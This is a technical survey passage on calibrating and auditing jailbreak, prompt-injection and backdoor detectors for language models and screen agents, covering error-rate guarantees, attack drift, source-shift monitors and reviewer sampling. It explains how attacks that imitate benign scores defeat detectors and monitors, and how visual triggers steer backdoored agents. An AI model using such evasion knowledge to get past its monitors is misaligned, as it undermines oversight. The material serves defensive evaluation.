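When *b* is smaller than 1 − λ, the estimated benign share is too low and SAFER rejects too much, but the FAR is usually safe. When *b* is larger, the estimate is too high and the FAR can exceed its target. For example, if the true benign share is 80% and λ is 0.9, a rise in *b* from 10% to just 11.25% raises the estimate to 90%, the level at which uncapped SAFER accepts the whole batch at a 10% target. *b* could be too large if a team calibrates on deliberately difficult benign prompts, because ordinary traffic would then have more low scores than the calibration set.

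## When attacks change or imitate benign inputs

Attacks change, as benign traffic does, and the effect on a guarantee depends on how they change. Attackers may invent a new method without targeting any particular detector, producing prompts that score differently from those a team has collected. Or they may adapt to the detector by looking for malicious inputs that score like ordinary benign ones. The table shows which guarantees still hold, assuming that benign traffic continues to match the calibration data.

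| Guarantee | New attack method | Imitation of benign scores |
|---|---|---|
| False rejection limit set on benign data | Holds | Holds |
| Miss rate limit set on known attacks, as in Conf-Guard | No longer guaranteed | No longer guaranteed |
| FAR limit from p-values ranked against known attacks | No longer guaranteed | No longer guaranteed |
| FAR limit from the separation assumption, as in SAFER | Holds if the new attacks stay out of the range reserved for benign inputs | Fails |
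| FAR measured on a reviewed sample of accepted inputs | Holds for the period of the sample | Holds for that period if reviewers recognise the attacks |

A limit on false rejections still holds when attacks change or imitate benign inputs, because its proof requires no assumptions about attacks. A limit on the miss rate is guaranteed only for attacks that are exchangeable with the calibration attacks. Suppose a threshold misses 10% of known attacks and 30% of attacks that use a new method. If the new method makes up 40% of attacks, the overall miss rate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%. The limit can still hold if the new attacks happen to score high, as it did in most of Conf-Guard's tests on unseen strategies.

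SAFER handles new attack methods better because it uses the batch itself to estimate how the current attacks score. Attacks that imitate benign inputs violate its separation assumption. In the earlier calculation, having 5% of attacks in the reserved range was enough to make the uncapped procedure accept a whole batch.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measures how quickly a detector gets worse at catching jailbreaks as new ones appear. Its dataset has about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 benign ones, dated from February to December 2023. The benign prompts come from WildChat, and about 900 of the jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites. The other 3,000 were simulated from archived votes on JailbreakChat, a website where people rated jailbreak templates. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten prompts from 76 templates,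 favouring templates that had many votes or were gaining them quickly, and added a harmful request to each.

A classifier was trained on the first month of data and then left unchanged. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. If a team had correctly established a 1% limit on the miss rate in the first month, the actual rate would have been more than five times that limit by the end.

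They also retrained the classifier every week, either with human labels for all the new prompts or with labels from the previous week's classifier. The table shows the share of jailbreaks that each version caught over the whole test period.

| Training | Detection at 1% false rejections | Detection at 0.1% false rejections |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
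| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter 0.1% level, retraining the classifier on its own labels cut the miss rate from 4.2% to 0.3%. At the 1% level, retraining cut it by 1.8 percentage points, less than the two-point margin of error for the classifier without retraining. The difference at the 0.1% level was larger in the last month, when the classifier caught 94.5% of jailbreaks without retraining and 99.7% with it.

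The false rejection rates in the table were measured on the test data, so they don't show whether a threshold chosen in advance would have kept the rate at 0.1%. That rate also depends on fewer than 20 benign prompts.

### Training on the detector's own labels

Self-training avoids manual labelling, but it works only if the detector's labels are nearly always right. If the detector misses an attack, it labels that attack benign, and the next version learns to accept similar attacks.

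Piet and colleagues found this limit when they started with one week of human labels instead of a month. At a false rejection rate of 0.3%, weekly self-training caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% for human labels and 95.5% for no retraining. Monthly self-training caught 95.6%, barely more than no retraining. At a false rejection rate of 1%, weekly self-training caught slightly fewer jailbreaks than the classifier without retraining, and it couldn't reach a rate of 0.1%.

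The dataset probably makes self-training look easier than it would be elsewhere. Its 3,000 prompts come from 76 templates, an average of about 40 prompts each, so most simulated attacks in a given week probably reuse a template the detector has already seen. Piet and colleagues also left out multi-turn conversations, jailbreaks written for a single request, and attackers who adapt to the detector.

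Each retrained model needs a new threshold. To limit false rejections, a team can rescore the same held-out benign prompts every week. To limit the miss rate, it needs recent attacks labeled by reviewers, because the detector labels every attack it misses as benign. The dataset contains about 90 jailbreaks a week, and an upper confidence limit below 1% on the miss rate requires at least 368 attacks without a miss. Collecting that many would take about four weeks, during which the team would retrain the detector four times.

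### Learning a new method from a few examples

Later studies have found larger losses when a type of attack is completely absent from the training data. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, trained a classifier on synthetic prompt injections. On a random tenth of the data, which contained the same types of attack as the rest, the classifier labelled every prompt correctly. When Akhi withheld three types from training, the classifier's accuracy was 75.5% on a test set made up mostly of those types. Labelling every prompt malicious would have been 66% accurate. In a repeat of the experiment, the classifier caught every attack of two familiar types but only 18% of obfuscated attacks.

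The random test doesn't reveal this weakness because its attacks are exchangeable with the training attacks. Any miss rate limit calibrated on such a sample would also fail to account for it. Adding a few examples to the training set can greatly reduce the weakness. After Akhi added 24 examples of two withheld types, performance on a related test rose from 66.7% to 96.5%.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates such updates for a detector sold by Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. Staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, and the system retrains the detector. An update takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without further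 help. Some of these threats were new harmful topics in plain wording rather than jailbreaks. The 16 to 24 hours appear to start when staff confirm a threat, so they exclude the time before anyone notices it.

Some systems try to shorten that wait by automatically looking for unfamiliar prompts. The detector in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) trains on prompts it flags as unlike its training data. It needed a median of 2 updates, with a range of 2 to 38, to reach its best detection rate on a new jailbreak. Ming and colleagues object that harmful prompts resembling ordinary traffic may never trigger such an update.

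Leong's monitor used the last 100 scores from a safety classifier. It detected 86.8% of changes without raising an alarm on a matching stream that had no change, and its alarms took about 40 inputs on average. But in most of these tests, the traffic switched from benign prompts to mostly harmful ones. If attacks make up 1% of traffic, a new attack method affects only about one score in 100, and a monitor of all traffic is unlikely to detect it.

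### Persist-3 and SR-DKW

Persist-3 avoids this dilution by looking only at attack prompts. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, designed it to raise an alarm when no known attack method explains the latest attacks. They use "source" for an attack method applied to a particular model. The procedure has five steps:

1. Reduce the model's internal representation of each prompt to at most 32 numbers, and measure its Mahalanobis distance from the average prompt of each known source.
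2. Compute a conformal p-value against each source by ranking that distance among the distances of held-out attacks from the same source.
3. For each source, average −ln *p* over the last ten prompts. This average is the evidence against the source.
4. Take the minimum over all known sources.
5. Raise an alarm if the minimum reaches a threshold τ for three prompts in a row.

The minimum is necessary because attacks from one known source always look unusual relative to the others. The example below has three known sources and a threshold of 2.56, the value used in the main tests.

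| Last ten prompts | Evidence against A | Evidence against B | Evidence against C | Minimum | Above 2.56? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from A | 1.0 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 1.0 | No |
| All from a new source | 3.8 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 2.9 | Yes |
| Five from A, five from B | 2.75 | 2.65 | 3.7 | 2.65 | Yes |

When the prompts come from A, their p-values against A are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so −ln *p* averages about 1. In the last row, both sources are known but neither fits all ten prompts, so Persist-3 can raise a false alarm just after attackers switch from one known method to another. In one set of tests, these false alarms occurred in 507 of 10,640 streams, always within 11 prompts of the switch.

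SR-DKW, the comparator, combines the sources before it adds up the evidence. For each prompt it takes the largest p-value over the known sources, after adding a margin to each from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. It then updates a running total:

$$R_t = (1 + R_{t-1})\,\big(1 + \lambda(1 - 2\tilde p_t)\big)$$

Here *p̃*ₜ is the adjusted p-value and λ is a number between 0 and 1. A p-value below one half multiplies the total by more than 1, and a p-value above one half multiplies it by less than 1. With λ at 0.5, ten prompts in a row with a p-value of 0.1 raise the total from zero to 98. Every earlier prompt still counts toward the total, so weak evidence can accumulate over hundreds of prompts.

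### The false-alarm bound

A false alarm here means an alarm while every attack comes from a known source. It has nothing to do with rejecting benign inputs. For Persist-3, Qian and colleagues prove that if the latest attacks come from a known source *j*,

$$\Pr(\text{alarm at prompt } t) \le \exp\!\left(-22\left(\frac{\tau-\mu_j}{\ln(n_j+1)}\right)^{2}\right)$$

where μⱼ is the average evidence that attacks from source *j* produce against their own source, and *n*ⱼ is the number of calibration attacks from it. The number 22 (rounded) follows from the window of ten prompts and the three crossings. An alarm uses three overlapping windows, which together cover 12 prompts.

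The probability is conditional on the calibration data and the threshold, which must stay fixed and not depend on the stream. All 12 prompts must be independent draws from one known source, and τ must exceed μⱼ. An attacker who sends many variations of one prompt violates the independence assumption. The bound applies to a single prompt position chosen in advance, not to the whole stream.

With τ at 2.56, μⱼ at 1 and 99 calibration attacks, the bound is about 8%. With 999 calibration attacks it rises to 33%, because the evidence from one prompt can be larger. Summing either bound over 1,000 prompts gives no useful limit. The low false-alarm rates in practice come from the choice of threshold. Qian and colleagues chose the lowest threshold at which an alarm was raised on at most 1% of validation streams from a single known source and at most 5% of streams that switched between known sources.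 They state that the theorem doesn't guarantee a preset false-alarm rate for a threshold chosen this way.

### Detection and memory

Qian and colleagues tested both methods with 11 attack sources and four chat models, treating one source at a time as unseen. Each stream had 1,000 attack prompts and switched sources halfway.

| Result | Persist-3 | SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to an unseen source detected | 45.8% | 64.8% |
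| False alarms with one known source | 0 of 1,835 streams | 0 of 1,835 streams |
| False alarms with a switch between known sources | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Prompts that affect a decision | Last 12 | Whole stream |

SR-DKW's advantage comes largely from using a long history of prompts. When Qian and colleagues limited it to the last ten prompts, its detection rate fell to 37.7%, below Persist-3's. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 34% to 63% for Persist-3 and 49% to 79% for SR-DKW without this limit.

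A long memory can also cause more false alarms. In a separate test with fixed thresholds and streams from one known source, close to zero percent of streams had raised a false alarm after 40 prompts with either method. After 1,000 prompts, 1.0% had done so with Persist-3 and 14.8% with SR-DKW. Operators should therefore calibrate SR-DKW on streams as long as those it will monitor.

Both methods detect a new source more easily the farther it is from the nearest known source. Across the 11 sources, the correlation between this distance and Persist-3's detection rate was 0.98. The detection theorem guarantees much less than the tests achieved. With eight known sources, 99 calibration attacks from each, and average evidence one unit above the threshold against every source, it guarantees a 90% chance of detection only if the window contains at least 59 prompts.

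An alarm doesn't identify which prompts to block, so Qian and colleagues assume that the operator responds by escalating every later prompt in the stream, for example to a stricter review. They replayed recorded attacks on Llama-2, including 1,729 that had originally succeeded, and counted how many the combined system would have blocked or escalated.

| Detector | Alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
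|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The gains were 7 to 10 percentage points, but at least half of the successful attacks still got through. Escalating more prompts can never lower these percentages, so the number of extra escalations matters too. Of every 100 additional prompts the monitors escalated, five to eight were attacks that had originally succeeded. The test assumes the review stops every harmful reply.

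### A stream that contains only attacks

These streams contain only attacks, so in practice something has to separate attacks from benign traffic before they reach Persist-3. If an ordinary detector does this, the attacks it misses never reach Persist-3, and those may be the ones that use a new method.

The detector's false rejections cause a second problem. In the earlier example with attacks at 1% of traffic, 495 of the 575 rejected inputs are benign. Since these don't resemble any known attack source, they could set off the alarm by themselves. For attacks to make up 95% of the rejected inputs, the false rejection rate would have to be about 0.04%.

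Different attackers also use different methods at the same time, but the theorem requires 12 consecutive prompts from one source. When Qian and colleagues switched between known sources every five prompts, Persist-3 raised a false alarm in 61% of streams, compared with 2.7% when they switched every 40 prompts. Monitoring each account separately would make more sense, starting with accounts that reviewers have already linked to attacks, but perhaps few accounts send enough attacks to fill the window.

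### When the scores are the same

Tehabsim and colleagues note that attackers who know about a detector have evaded monitors of a model's internal activity. Neither Piet and colleagues nor Qian and colleagues include such attackers in their tests, so the detection rates they report are little evidence of how well their detectors would work against them. A mathematical limit still applies, whatever technique an attacker uses.

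If malicious and benign inputs have exactly the same distribution of scores, any rule that decides from the score alone accepts the same share of both. The miss rate *m* is therefore 1 − *r*, and the FAR equals the malicious share π, as it would without a detector. Changing the threshold or adding calibration data cannot lower the FAR.

Remembering p-values from earlier prompts does not help a detector distinguish sources whose p-values have the same distribution. Qian and colleagues prove this for attack sources in an appendix. If prompts from an unseen source have the same joint distribution of p-values as prompts from a known one, then the alarm times of any detector that uses only those p-values have the same distribution for both sources. The proof assumes that prompts are independent, so the distribution of a sequence is the product of the distributions for single prompts. If the single-prompt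 distributions match, the sequence distributions do too. The same argument applies when benign inputs replace the known source.

Near-imitation is almost as damaging. Let *D* be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of scores. The share of attacks that a rule catches can exceed its false rejection rate by at most *D*:

$$1 - m \le r + D$$

If *D* is 10% and the false rejection rate is 5%, no rule catches more than 15% of attacks. If 20% of inputs are malicious, the FAR is then at least 18.3%. Lowering it to 5% would require missing at most 20% of attacks, which is possible only if *D* is at least 75%. As long as *D* is above zero, small differences can still add up over a long stream from the same attacker, which is how SR-DKW finds sources that Persist-3 misses.

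The limit applies to a score, not to the input itself. Persist-3 reduces each prompt to 32 numbers and can't detect any difference lost in that step. In one test, using only 8 numbers lowered its detection rate from 47% to 35%, and using 64 didn't improve it. A second score may differ between attacks and benign inputs even when the first doesn't. Leong found that a second classifier, which the attack hadn't targeted, flagged 37 of 49 attack prompts that the first had wrongly scored as safe. But an attacker who knows about the second classifier can target it too.

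Imitation is harder if the score measures what a prompt does to the model. Piet and colleagues propose such a test, active monitoring, for prompts that have produced a harmful reply. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, and the system combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. The system flags the prompt if the replies cover at least five kinds of harm. At a false rejection rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies.

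Active monitoring also caught more unfamiliar attacks than the self-trained classifier did. On two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that were absent from the training data, it caught 40% and 59% of prompts, compared with 9% and 12% for the classifier. But it misses jailbreaks that work for only one request, and it can't start until the model has replied. To use it for blocking, an operator would have to hold back each suspicious reply while the system generated and checked ten more.

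## Checking a claimed guarantee

A detector can meet a claimed 1% error limit and still let most attacks through if the limit applies to a different kind of error or comes from unsuitable data. Asking these six questions in order shows what a claim covers.

1. Which rate does it limit? The formal definition settles this, but the name may not. Punjabi uses "Type I error" for rejecting a benign prompt. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), a paper on backdoors in models that match images with text, uses it for accepting a poisoned input, so its bound is on the miss rate. The unit matters too, because a 1% limit per turn allows many more false alarms than a 1% limit per conversation.
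2. Is the guarantee marginal, high-probability or asymptotic? A marginal limit can fail for the one calibration set a team has. An asymptotic limit needs support from experiments at the intended target. Hu and colleagues tested SAFER with FAR targets from 1% to 15%, so they have no results for a target of 0.1%.
3. Which inputs determined the threshold, and when did the team collect them? Tehabsim and colleagues recommend measuring false rejections on traffic like that in deployment. The date matters most for limits that depend on known attacks, since the classifier that Piet and colleagues left unchanged missed far more jailbreaks after nine months.
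4. What was the malicious share? A FAR measured when 20% of inputs are attacks doesn't apply to traffic with 1%.
5. Which attack families did the test include? In a version of Conf-Guard that decides before the model replies, the first malicious prompt got through in 2% of attacks on one test set and 62% on another. Zhang and colleagues set both thresholds to refuse 5% of benign conversations.
6. How many benign inputs does the detector reject at that threshold? Rejecting everything brings both the miss rate and the FAR to zero.

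| Procedure | Rate bounded | Data needed | Main assumption | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xian and colleagues | False rejection rate | Benign inputs, 1,000 by default | Calibration and new benign inputs are independent draws from one distribution | High-probability |
| Punjabi's calibration | False rejection rate | Paraphrases of each prompt | A benign prompt is exchangeable with its paraphrases | Marginal |
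| SAFER | FAR | Benign inputs and a whole batch of traffic | No attack scores like the most ordinary benign inputs | Asymptotic |
| *OSCS* | FAR | Live traffic, no attack examples | Conditions that the paper calls mild | Asymptotic |
| Conf-Guard | Miss rate, per conversation | Attack conversations, labelled by turn | New attacks are exchangeable with the calibration attacks | Marginal |
| Persist-3 | Alarms while every attack comes from a known source | Examples from each known source | The last 12 prompts are independent draws from one known source | Holds for one point in the stream and a fixed threshold |

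None of the six bounds the false acceptance rate (FAR) for a stated sample size, and Persist-3 doesn't bound any of the three rates. An operator who needs a number for the FAR therefore has to measure it.

### Clopper-Pearson limits

A Clopper-Pearson interval converts a count of errors into a range for the true error rate. For *x* errors in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit is the rate *p* that satisfies

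$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(n,p) \le x\big) = 0.05$$

A test supports a false acceptance rate of at most *p*, with 95% confidence, if any higher rate would produce so few errors less than 5% of the time. With no errors in *n* independent trials, the limit satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Supporting a limit of 1% therefore takes 299 trials without an error, and a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995. Each error raises the number of trials needed to support the same limit.

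| Errors found | Trials needed for a 1% limit | Trials needed for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 773 | 7,752 |

These limits are one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% risk at each end, which raises the first row to 368 and 3,688 trials. The earlier figure of 368 attacks without a miss is two-sided. For either kind of limit, the tester has to choose the number of trials in advance, because testing until the limit looks good enough will eventually produce a misleading one.

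The trials must also be independent. Qian and colleagues saw no false alarms from Persist-3 in 1,835 streams that each came from one known source, which would give an upper limit of 0.16% if the streams were independent. But all the streams came from the same 11 attack sources, so the real uncertainty is larger. SR-RAW, a version of their comparison method without the safety margin on its p-values, raised false alarms in eight of these streams and detected more unseen sources, 72% compared with 65%.

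### A worked case: IDEA

*IDEA* presents a backdoor detector for agents that carry out instructions by clicking and typing on a screen. The trigger is something visible on the screen, such as an icon in a corner, that makes a backdoored agent take an action the attacker chose. Before each action, the detector measures how unusual the agent's internal state is, and about 95% of clean steps pass without further checks. For any step that doesn't pass, it tries different instructions and blurs parts of the screen. It raises an alarm if changing the instruction affects the agent's state less than usual, or if blurring one region affects it more than usual.

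The claim is that the detector flags at most 1% of clean steps. This is a marginal limit on false rejections, calibrated only on clean steps, and it doesn't limit the miss rate or the FAR. It also applies to each step rather than each task. If the detector flags each clean step independently with probability 0.7%, it will interrupt 13% of clean 20-step tasks.

The developers split their data by application, so that no app supplied both calibration and test steps. This test is realistic because users will open apps that aren't in the calibration set. But steps within one app tend to resemble each other, as paraphrases of one prompt do. They aren't strictly exchangeable with a step from a new app, so the proof covers this test only approximately. On an earlier split with overlapping episodes, which according to the paper can't support the guarantee, the detector flagged 1.6% to 2.0% of clean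 steps.

Most calibration scores are tied, because every step that passes the first check gets the lowest possible score. The detector raises an alarm only when a score is strictly above the threshold, so ties can't add false alarms. They do little harm here, since a 1% threshold falls among the 5% of clean steps that get a full check. Two other detectors in the paper had so few distinct scores that attacks tied with the threshold. These detectors never raised an alarm, so they met any limit on false alarms but caught no attacks.

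For the two hardest attacks, the final calibration sets had only 246 to 359 steps, so the threshold was the second- or third-highest score. If steps were independent, the true false rejection rate would exceed 1% for 20% to 42% of such calibration sets, depending on their size.

Over 20 random splits, the average false rejection rate was 0.6% to 0.8%, depending on the attack used to train the agent. For one of these agents, whose trigger is a pop-up banner, the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.6% to 1.1%. According to the paper, this is too narrow because the splits reuse the same data, and only 1,526 of the 6,255 test steps are distinct. An observed rate of 0.8% in 1,526 independent steps would give an interval of 0.4% to 1.4%. The developers also resampled whole apps, which gave 0.5% to 1.2%. The average is within the target, but the true rate could be slightly above it.

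In the worst split, the detector flagged 7 of 298 clean steps, or 2.3%, with an interval of 0.9% to 4.8%. This result is consistent with a marginal guarantee, but a team with that calibration set might get more than twice as many false alarms as it planned for.

At the 1% target, the detector caught at least 99.9% of attacks in three of the five families. It caught 96% when the trigger was an icon in a random position and 90% when it was a faint pattern over the whole screen. These figures count only steps where the agent obeyed the trigger.

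The developers chose the scoring formula after seeing results for those five families, so they froze the code and tested two more backdoored agents, one with a new trigger and the other built on a different model. The detector caught 97.5% and 88.3% of the attacks, with false rejection rates of 0.9% and 0.8%. The 0.9% rate comes from 800 clean steps, so its confidence interval is about 0.4% to 1.8%. With an observed rate of 0.8%, showing that the true rate is below 1% would take roughly 7,000 independent steps.

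### Labelling a sample of accepted inputs

An operator can measure the FAR, without any assumption about the attacks, by having reviewers label a random sample of accepted inputs.

Suppose a detector accepts one million inputs in a week. The operator draws 2,995 of them at random, and reviewers find no attacks. The operator can then be 95% confident that at most 1,000 of that week's accepted inputs (0.1%) were malicious. One attack in the sample would raise the limit to 0.16%, and three would raise it to 0.26%.

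A sample of this size often fails to confirm a target that the detector meets. If the true FAR is 0.05%, half the target, there is only a 22% chance that the sample contains no attacks. With about 19,440 labels, the operator could find up to 12 attacks and still confirm the 0.1% target, which raises the chance of confirming it to about 80%. At a minute per label, the larger sample takes 324 hours to label instead of 50.

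The result applies only to the week of the sample. If attackers find a template the following Monday that the detector misses, the FAR can rise, and last week's labels won't show it. Even within the week, the result is an average. If 900 attacks got through in one hour, they would make up about 15% of the inputs accepted in that hour but less than 0.1% of the week's total. Repeating the audit every week keeps the result current, but each 95% limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so two or three could be wrong each year.

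### Labelling errors

Reviewers make mistakes, and at a target of 0.1% even a small error rate matters more than the attacks do. Suppose the true FAR is exactly 0.1%, and reviewers recognise 90% of attacks but also label 1% of benign inputs malicious. In a sample of 100,000 accepted inputs, the labels would be:

| | Inputs | Labelled malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 90 |
| Benign inputs | 99,900 | 999 |
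| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 |

The measured FAR is 1.09%, eleven times the true value, and it would be 1% even if no attacks had got through. The real labelling error rate may be higher than 1%. Tehabsim and colleagues found that labels from the public benchmarks HarmBench and StrongREJECT did not reliably indicate actionable harm.

Subtracting the expected number of mistakes solves the problem only if the operator knows the reviewers' error rate very precisely. An error rate of 1%, estimated from 1,000 inputs known to be benign, has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, three times the target. A second review of every input labelled malicious works better. In the sample of 2,995, reviewers would wrongly flag about 30 benign inputs, few enough for an expert to examine closely.

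A second review of flagged inputs can't recover the attacks that reviewers overlooked. If reviewers recognise only half of all attacks, finding none in 2,995 inputs supports a limit of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. If the trigger is an ordinary-looking verb tense that they never recognise, they will find no attacks however many there are. The operator can test reviewers by secretly adding known attacks to the sample. If reviewers recognise all of 59 such attacks, the operator can be 95% confident that they recognise at least 95% of similar attacks. The test doesn't support that confidence for attacks with an unknown trigger.

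### A million accepted inputs at a FAR of 0.1%

Even an accurately measured FAR doesn't show how well the detector works. At a FAR of 0.1%, one million accepted inputs include 1,000 malicious ones. The table shows three services with exactly this result, and each rejects 1% of benign inputs.

| Attacks sent | Malicious share | Attacks accepted | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 100% |
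| 10,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 250,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 0.4% |

The first detector stops no attacks and the third stops nearly all of them. Readers can't tell them apart from the FAR alone, so a report should also state the share of inputs that are malicious. The operator can estimate that share by having reviewers label a random sample of both rejected and accepted inputs.

The report should include the number of accepted attacks because harm depends on that number, not on how many benign inputs accompany them. If benign traffic grows tenfold and the detector accepts the same 1,000 attacks, the FAR falls to about 0.01%, but users are no safer. If attacks also grow tenfold, the FAR stays at 0.1% while the number of accepted attacks rises to 10,000. Accepting 10,000 attacks may be tolerable for a filter that blocks insults, but even 1,000 may be far too many for an agent that can make payments.
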